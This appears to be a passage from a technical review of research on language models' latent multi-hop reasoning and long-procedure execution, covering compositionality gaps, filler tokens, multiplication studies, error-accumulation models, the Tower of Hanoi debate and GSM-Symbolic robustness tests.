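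Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini's score fell because it recalls award winners unusually well and the subset left them out.

Greenblatt also tested sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death. A model can recall both facts at the same time and then only has to add them. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of such sums right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. Any of these models can do the extra step on its own, so the difficulty lies in doing it after the others.

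### Why counting to 300 helps

Filler tokens are text with no information relevant to the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Adding these numbers nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions and Opus 4's on two-hop questions. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

Filler gives a network more positions at which to compute before it answers. Unlike a chain of thought, it doesn't give the network more layers in sequence, because the input is always the next number in the count and the model's intermediate results are never fed back into the first layer. Extra positions may still help if they give the network more chances to find each fact in an early enough layer.

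*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that adding filler dots improved accuracy in two Chinese models with downloadable weights. One of its tasks asks for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, so the model must first identify the city and then its last letter. Adding dots raised DeepSeek V3 from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%, but a version of Qwen 3 only from 43% to 47%. Filler before the question didn't help, which would be expected if the network uses the extra positions to process a question it has already read.

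Because the weights are public, the researchers could also examine the model's internal vectors at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two atomic numbers, they could read the first number from the vectors at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were present but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved both facts but failed to combine them. This is the compositionality gap as it appears in the model's vectors, although the second step here is addition rather than another lookup.

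Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the answers depend on these vectors. They took the stored computation at 100 dots from one question and inserted it into another question that added the same number to a different fact. In 13% of cases, the model gave the answer to the first question. The effect on the remaining answers was usually weaker but in the same direction.

### Facts given in the prompt

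In a separate test, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of years and Nobel Prize winners, so the model didn't have to recall any facts. With the tables and the question repeated, it got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 had done worse than Opus 4 when answering the same kinds of question from memory. Greenblatt points out that the version with tables only requires matching strings of text, so it doesn't measure the use of knowledge. But the result shows that a current model can chain four lookups within its layers, and that much of its trouble with stored facts comes from retrieving them.

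Allen-Zhu's models, with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly failed at two-hop questions even when the prompt contained the facts. Llama 3 8B did better than chance in Balesni and colleagues' version of the test. It is about as large as Allen-Zhu's largest models, so size alone can't explain the difference, but it was trained on far more text and went through post-training. The two tests also differ in wording and in how they score answers.

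### Small base models and later large ones

The models in Greenblatt's test had all been post-trained. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small base models on 20 hand-written chains, such as the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The table shows how many they got right.

| Base model | First hop | Second hop | Combined question | Combined question, reworded |
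|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 |

Models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters therefore answered nearly every single-fact question correctly, but combined the facts correctly in a little over half of cases. Qwen3-1.7B had a compositionality gap of 40% with one wording and 30% with the other. When the models made a mistake, they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that they completed the first hop but not the second.

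The score of 12 out of 20 is much higher than GPT-4's 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions, but Yavuz wasn't trying to rule out shortcuts. "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" appear together very often, so a model could answer that question without using the fact that the tower is in France. With only 20 chains, a difference of two or three answers also means little. The small models probably combine facts successfully well under half the time, and the comparison mostly shows how much the score depends on the choice of questions.

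OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without a chain of thought. In a selection of hard examples, Sol did badly on all of them, while Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest.

Redwood Research's broader measurements of immediate answers are consistent with these findings. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* projects that models will go from immediately completing tasks that take humans three minutes, as GPT-5.5 does, to tasks that take about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. The projection is uncertain because the data are compatible with a doubling time as short as 167 days or as long as 691. Even at the slower rate, by 2030 models would immediately answer questions that take humans almost ten minutes.

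## Long procedures, from multiplication to puzzles

Some procedures take far more steps than answering a two-hop question. Working out 4,871 × 3,926 on paper takes 16 one-digit products and a long series of carries and additions. The same rules work for numbers of any length, so researchers can make the problem longer without making any single step harder. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three such procedures. They concluded that the models mostly matched pieces of computation from their training instead of following a procedure.

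### Tasks as graphs of intermediate results

Dziri and colleagues draw each task as a graph. Every value in the calculation is a node, and arrows lead to it from the values needed to compute it. The table shows one way to break down 7 × 49.

| Value | How to get it | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 9 | Given in the question | 0 |
| 63 | 7 × 9 | 1 |
| 28 | 7 × 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Last digit of 63 | 2 |
| 6 | Carry from 63 | 2 |
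| 34 | 28 + 6 | 3 |
| 343 | 34 followed by 3 | 4 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest chain of arrows leading to it from the given digits. The task's reasoning depth is the highest layer, here 4, and corresponds to proof depth in a deduction problem.

Reasoning width is meant to measure how many values a solver must track at once, but Dziri and colleagues define it as the most common distance between a node and the nearest given digit, not as a number of values. Average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth, is easier to interpret, and is 9 / 4 = 2.25 for this graph. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider because they add carries and more products that a solver could compute in parallel.

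### Multiplication, logic puzzles and picking numbers

The multiplication problems use numbers of up to five digits. In the logic puzzles, the model has to work out from clues who lives in which house in a row and what each person likes or owns. One clue might be that Arnold lives in the third house, and another that Eric loves basketball. Each node in a puzzle's graph is a partly filled table of answers.

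In the third task, the model has to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two of them are neighbors. The standard solution is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by first solving smaller versions of it. It starts at the end of the list and computes the best total from each position onwards:

best(i) = max( best(i+1), a(i) + best(i+2), 0 )

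Here a(i) is the number at position i. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best totals from the last position to the first are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, so the answer is to choose the 3 and the 5.

On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. *Faith and fate*, a short summary of the paper (Dziri, 2023), reports that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Worked examples that showed every step raised the three-digit score to 92%, but accuracy on the largest problems stayed near zero.

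Pre-training may have included too few of these problems, so Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. For multiplication they used 1.8 million problems, covering every size up to 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included all the written steps, although these went only up to 3 × 2 digits. Training for much longer, at a cost of $50,000 without steps and $40,000 with them, didn't help.

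Most language models split long numbers into chunks of several digits, which could make multiplication harder to learn. But GPT-2 XL still failed on three-digit problems after training from scratch on 90 million problems with one token per digit.

### Evidence that models matched pieces of computation

Some digits of a product are much easier to get right than others. Dziri and colleagues measured this with relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an output digit Y that disappears once the input digits X are known:

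relative information gain = ( H(Y) − H(Y | X) ) / H(Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The last digits of the two numbers completely determine the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1. The two first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. The middle digits depend on almost all the input digits. As expected, models often got the first and last digits right and the rest wrong, so a partly correct answer is poor evidence that a model is doing long multiplication.

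The main evidence for matching comes from the training data. For each value the model wrote down in a test problem, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the same value, with all the calculations leading to it, appeared in training. These pieces of computation had appeared in training much more often when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong.

Difficulty could explain some of this correlation. Problems with zeros and few carries involve simpler pieces, which probably recur more often in training, but they are also easier for a model that follows the rules imperfectly. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the number of digits times the number of non-zero digits strongly predicts accuracy, and *Close enough?* (2026) found that accuracy in small Qwen models falls as the number of carries rises. A better test would compare equally difficult problems, some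 with pieces that were common in training and others with pieces that were rare.

Dziri and colleagues also compared the steps the models wrote with the correct ones. The models more often calculated correctly from a wrong earlier result than incorrectly from correct inputs, so most of their single steps were sound. But 82.3% of the correct answers to 4 × 2-digit problems, a size missing from the training examples with written steps, came with at least one error in the steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised these products. In any case, the written steps can't have fully determined those answers.

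### Multiplication since 2023

Later work showed that small networks can learn multiplication if their training is set up differently. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, solved every test problem at all four problem sizes after fine-tuning on written steps. GPT-4, with only a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 77% on the smallest problems and 0% on the largest.

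Networks can also learn to do these steps internally. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers from 2% to 96% without any written steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers. They started with examples that contained every step and removed a few more tokens of the steps in each round of training, until only the question and answer remained. The network reached 100% accuracy. When trained only on questions and answers, it stayed below 1%, as did a 12-layer network.

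Bai and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, the network learned the digits at the two ends of the product but never the middle ones. To get a middle digit, the network has to add several products and the carry from the previous column. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408. When the researchers also trained the network to predict these column totals, it reached 99% accuracy without any written steps. As with BERT on the SimpleLogic deduction puzzles, the network had the capacity for the task, but ordinary training didn't produce the solution.

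These networks either fail on sizes they didn't train on or haven't been shown to handle them. A network built for the task can handle much larger problems. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) lays out the digit products on a grid and trains a network with 321 parameters to apply one small rule repeatedly to neighboring cells. The network trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. This is little evidence about language models, because Wei designed the grid for multiplication, but it shows how simple each step is.

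Large models now multiply much better if they can write out their reasoning first. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that reasoned little or not at all did very poorly on multiplication, and on average got at most 60% of the significant digits correct before their first error. Scores improved only when the models could reason at length, which took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single hard calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators and saw no sign of them in the reasoning, but they couldn't rule out hidden tools, so the scores are upper bounds on what the models can do unaided.

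### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the answer, its chance of completing n steps correctly is pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, it completes 20 steps correctly 36% of the time. Its success rate falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the model complete about ten times as many steps at the same success rate.

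Some errors in long procedures look like independent slips, with a small chance of one at each step. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were "close carries", in which the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. For example, it might answer 39 to 10 + 19. About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has around 19 chances for this mistake. A model that made it 1% of the time would get through all 19 in about 83% of sums. Bie and colleagues found that close carries mostly fit this pattern of independent slips.

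GPT-5 made a different kind of error, usually shifting one number sideways relative to the other. It did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because it reads digits in groups of three. Its accuracy therefore sometimes rose as the numbers got longer, whereas pⁿ never rises with n.

Dziri and colleagues used a version of the same argument to suggest that Transformers may be inherently limited on long tasks. They assumed that a model makes an error with probability ε at each step and recovers from an earlier error with probability at most c. If s(n) is the chance of being right after n steps, then:

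s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c) × s(n−1) + c

As n grows, the upper bound on s(n) approaches c / (c + ε), so long tasks nearly always fail if c is close to zero. Dziri and colleagues argued that c is small because a model with a wrong intermediate result could only reach the right one by luck. That was reasonable for models that wrote out their steps without going back to check them. But if a model checks its work, and at each step makes errors 5% of the time and repairs an existing error 45% of the time, the bound approaches 90% as the task gets longer.

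The assumption of independence can also fail because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half of the problems and 91% on the other half, for an average of 95%. It would solve about 31% of 50-step problems, while a 95% chance of success at every step would give about 8% (0.95⁵⁰).

In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on chains of two or three programs. If the programs were independent steps, its accuracy on a chain would be its single-program accuracy squared for two programs and cubed for three. The table compares this prediction with the measured accuracy, in percent.

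| Task | One program | Two programs | Predicted | Three programs | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the program's output | 94.1 | 79.1 | 88.6 | 79.3 | 83.4 |
| Fill in a missing block of code | 69.5 | 17.4 | 48.3 | 16.2 | 33.5 |
| Translate from Java to C | 94.0 | 91.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 |

The models did better than predicted at translation and far worse at filling in code. In the code task, they often lost track of values passed between programs or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Part of the difficulty there is connecting the steps, which a per-step error rate doesn't measure.

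Checking each step can make a long task feasible even when single attempts often fail. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with 100 steps. A checker rejects half of all attempts, the model can try each step up to 12 times, and only 0.02% of the results that pass the check are wrong. The whole task then succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Without the checker, if all the rejected attempts were wrong, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰. The method depends on an accurate checker, because more retries don't make an accepted result more likely to be right.

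Retrying also doesn't help when the model can't do the task at all. Liu and colleagues gave small reasoning models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32. It never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

### Why writing the steps helps

Each written token gives a Transformer another pass through its fixed number of layers. Wei describes this as regaining one step of computation per token. A single layer can do many operations at once, but that only helps if they don't depend on each other.

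Suppose someone shuffles five cards according to a long list of instructions, and the task is to give the final order. A network could save time by merging neighboring shuffles into one, then merging the results, and so on. A list of 1,000 shuffles would take about ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long. A model that writes down the order after each shuffle needs to do only one shuffle at a time.

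*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) states this result formally. Without written steps, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. If it can write a number of steps polynomial in the input length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The card problem is outside TC⁰ if, as most complexity theorists believe, TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up.

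Multiplication is in TC⁰, so in principle a fixed number of layers is enough, provided the network gets wider as the numbers get longer. This is consistent with the two-layer network of Bai and colleagues. It also means that GPT-3 and GPT-4's poor multiplication scores aren't evidence that their networks were too shallow. The theorems don't guarantee that training will find suitable weights, or that a model will write its steps correctly and use them.

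### The dispute over the puzzles

By 2025, AI companies had trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who can be left together. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

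On the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did no better than ordinary versions of the same models. They did much better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. On the hardest puzzles, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, though they were well below their length limits. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models are fundamentally limited in general reasoning.

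Each additional disc doubles the number of moves, so a sudden collapse is less surprising. The table shows how often a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish without an error, and how long its answer would be, assuming ten tokens per move.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no error | Tokens for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 10,230 |
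| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% | 81,910 |

A model's score could therefore fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero even if its accuracy per move stayed the same. This wouldn't explain all of the study's results, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first error but only about four in River Crossing. Solving River Crossing requires searching for good moves, and the puzzle is much rarer in text.

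Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models had run into their output limits of about 64,000 tokens. This is correct for 13 discs or more, where the answer alone doesn't fit. It is a weaker explanation for failures at eight to ten discs, where the list of moves takes up a small part of the token limit, although models may also write out the moves while reasoning. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Stopping early leaves the puzzle unsolved, but it doesn't show that the model would have made mistakes.

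*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) tested the objection by letting models solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller portions. The models still had trouble at around eight discs, so output limits were at most part of the cause.

Lawsen's second objection is right. With a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' failures on these puzzles as errors. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, models easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The failures on small solvable versions, such as the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves, are still errors by the models of that time.

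Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and several of them wrote one correctly in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they knew the procedure, which is one of the most common exercises in programming textbooks, but not that they could carry it out themselves, as Shojaee and colleagues had asked. In practice, though, code is often the better way to run a long procedure. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers far more accurately when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying the result. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that when one model had to answer in text, its accuracy on network problems fell from 31.7% with 10 nodes to 0.5% with 10,000. Models that can write code solve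 many classic network problems by calling existing software.

Error correction can also help models solve long puzzles without code. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of a small model and took a vote among several answers. They also supplied the rule for choosing moves and split up the task themselves, so the result is evidence of reliable execution, not planning.

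### Accuracy from 5 to 50 steps

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, measured how accuracy changes with the number of steps by asking models to track a situation through 5 to 50 changes. The model follows a 3 × 3 grid of numbers as it rotates and shifts in one task, tracks seven variables in another, and updates alliances and rivalries among ten people in a third, where each change can imply others. They tested five models on 40 problems at each length. None was a reasoning model, but all wrote out their steps.

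Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall. The table gives its accuracy in percent, followed in brackets by the predicted accuracy pⁿ, where p is the per-step accuracy that fits each task best (98.7% for the variables, 92.9% for the grid and 86.3% for the alliances).

| Steps | Variables | Grid | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 (94) | 58 (69) | 35 (48) |
| 10 | 90 (88) | 25 (48) | 5 (23) |
| 20 | 68 (77) | 8 (23) | 0 (5) |
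| 30 | 58 (68) | 10 (11) | 8 (1) |
| 40 | 58 (59) | 8 (5) | 3 (0) |
| 50 | 55 (52) | 10 (3) | 5 (0) |

The formula fits the variables task reasonably well. In the other two tasks, accuracy dropped faster than predicted at first and then leveled off. We would expect this if some problems are much easier than others, perhaps because some sequences of moves partly cancel out.

Chapra and colleagues argue that pⁿ overestimates the chance of getting all n steps right, because an error spoils all the steps after it. But they define p as the chance of getting a step right when the previous state was right, so what happens after the first error can't change the probability of making no errors.

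They also checked the written steps against the correct ones. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of the correct answers came after a wrong step. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was 8% on the variables task and 56% on the alliances task. Its 6.2% accuracy on the alliances task is about 25 correct answers out of 400, and only about 11 of those came from correct steps. Scores that count only final answers therefore overstate the reasoning most on the hardest task. A model can reach the right answer by an unusual but valid route, but the researchers found no such route in the 20 correct answers with wrong steps that they examined from the alliances task.

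Making the model write more didn't help much. On 15-step alliance problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 0 of 20 right both with ordinary instructions and when it had to restate all the relationships after every change. A layout with a labeled slot for each person raised its score to 20%. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results show what written steps could do before reasoning models became common.

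### Long tasks at the end of 2026

Current models do far better on long tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take skilled humans an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour. METR estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

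If models failed at a constant rate, a one-hour horizon would mean a 50% chance of failure in each hour's worth of work, and a 27-hour horizon would mean a chance of about 2.5%. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks. The tasks mostly involve software, and the models can run their code and fix what doesn't work, so their success rate depends on how well they find errors as well as how rarely they make them.

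Mathematical proofs test long chains of steps more strictly, because a single gap can invalidate a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the result in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the previous six months. Models also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

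These results largely refute the claim that language models can't combine many steps. They come from systems with extensive post-training, long chains of thought and often many attempts, so they don't show how much of the ability pre-training provides. They also don't show that a model can carry out every simple procedure without tools. GPT-5.5, for example, was unreliable on the deepest Prolog deductions.

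## Changing the wording or numbers of a problem

Some tests keep the steps of a problem but change its names, numbers or phrasing. These changes should barely affect a model that follows a rule, but they should lower the accuracy of one that relies on having seen similar problems. Smaller models often did worse. RoBERTa-large compared ages reliably only between about 15 and 105, and BERT failed on logic problems from a new generator because it had relied on statistical features of the old problems. For larger models, the most widely discussed test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which produced thousands of variations on school arithmetic problems.

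### Turning school problems into templates

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It is public and popular, so its questions and answers may be in models' pre-training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its test questions into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could change, gave each a range of permitted values, and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number.

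In one original question, a set of 62 toys contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The task is to find the number of bouncy balls, which is 14. Changing the numbers so that the four kinds of toy still add up to the total gives a new question with a known answer and the same solution steps.

The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, or 5,000 in all. They manually reviewed ten random versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They then tested 25 models, most of them with 27 billion parameters or fewer. The prompt contained eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the results apply to written reasoning, not latent reasoning.

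### What lowered the scores

The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models. The last three columns are for harder versions of the templates, which add one condition, two conditions, or a sentence that does not affect the answer.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
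| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers lowered Gemma's and Phi's scores by six to eight points but did not affect Llama's or GPT-4o's. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names.

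Extra clauses reduce the small models' accuracy far more. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which is $31. Adding a clause that lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes makes the price $24, and adding a second that takes 25% off any bill over $10 makes it $18. Gemma lost about half its accuracy with two such clauses, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, lost none.

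Adding an irrelevant sentence was the only change that sharply lowered every model's accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185. When a shopping question included the fact that prices had been 10% lower the year before, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Several models did no better after being shown eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant sentence, though some weaker models improved a lot.

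Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that these models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

### Sampling error and larger numbers

The baseline in these comparisons is only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 93%, and its score of 82.1% on the new versions is within that range. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested the 25 models this way and found no significant difference for 21 of them. Three did worse on the new versions and one did better.

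Two of the four significant differences, including the only improvement, are doubtful. In the original results, the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have exactly the same scores and standard deviations on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, although the base and instruction-tuned versions score very differently on the original questions. This looks like a copying error.

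Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized how much scores varied among the 50 sets of new questions, but this variation is not a sign of fragile reasoning, because chance alone could produce it. Gemma 2 9B's scores on its best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. If a model had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about four points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

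In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but defended their own test, which treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact. This is hard to justify, since a different 100 questions would have given a different score. However, the test by Ivanova and colleagues is too cautious, because it treats the original and new questions as unrelated although they come from the same templates, and so it can miss real differences.

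In a third analysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) account for this with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. They reran 20 of the models and found a significant change in eight. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 such tests, so the effect is probably real in some of the models.

That effect may have more to do with arithmetic than with reasoning. The toy template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can't produce the original total of 62. Ivanova and colleagues used the models' accuracy on simple additions to estimate how often Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right. They estimated 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. However,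 this is only one template, and the same calculation for Llama 3 8B gives a difference of less than a point.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall. After they controlled for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. When the models wrote Python code and a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference. The result also depended on how the prompt formatted the worked examples. In five of the eight models, the change was not significant with any of the four other formats they tried.

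Extra clauses raise the same problem, because they add calculations as well as conditions, and small errors add up.

### Whether the irrelevant sentences were irrelevant

The statistical objection doesn't affect the largest drop. Ivanova and colleagues found that the irrelevant sentence significantly lowered the score of every model.

Another objection is that some of these sentences may be relevant. A reader might reasonably wonder why a question mentions that five kiwis were small. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its versions of the questions with irrelevant sentences, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant sentences for 945 questions. The models' scores dropped about as much as in the original study.

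GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added sentence was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One that passed was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls", which can't change a count of children. One that failed was about the same bags holding 8 kg each last season. On the 117 questions, the drops shrank to between zero and two points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that ambiguity causes part of the effect, but the filter was very strict. A careful reader would ignore how much the bags held last season, so the filter probably removed some fair but tricky sentences as well as ambiguous ones. The strictness is less of a concern because a second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. But with only 117 questions, a real drop of a few points could go unnoticed.

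It's also unclear how much of the original effect is due to ambiguity. The question was how many kiwis Oliver has, so the small ones should be counted.

### Accuracy that follows the probability of the answer

GSM-Symbolic does not show what a model does when it fails to follow a rule. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that, because pre-training teaches a model to produce probable text, the model should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

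One of their tasks is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the original sentence was probable, such as "The resolution of conflicts has to be based on the truth", and 13% when it was improbable. Its errors tended to make the text more ordinary. When the researchers changed the last word of a sentence so that it read "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own".

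McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well the answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common the answer is as text. Suppose a model's decoding favors "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times more likely at the end of that sentence. The model will then prefer "own" by 50 to 1. If it had learned the cipher perfectly, "own" would have zero probability given the letters, however common it was. The bias toward probable text is therefore strongest on tasks that a model has only partly learned.

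The researchers also found that GPT-4 did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. It sorted words alphabetically with 80% accuracy and in reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers in text, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both.

Training a model to reason reduced some of these effects. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview did nearly as well on the rare versions of five tasks as on the common ones. A gap reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with the same letter. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap is no smaller. o1-preview also wrote more reasoning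 for improbable answers, so these seem to be harder for it even when it gets them right.

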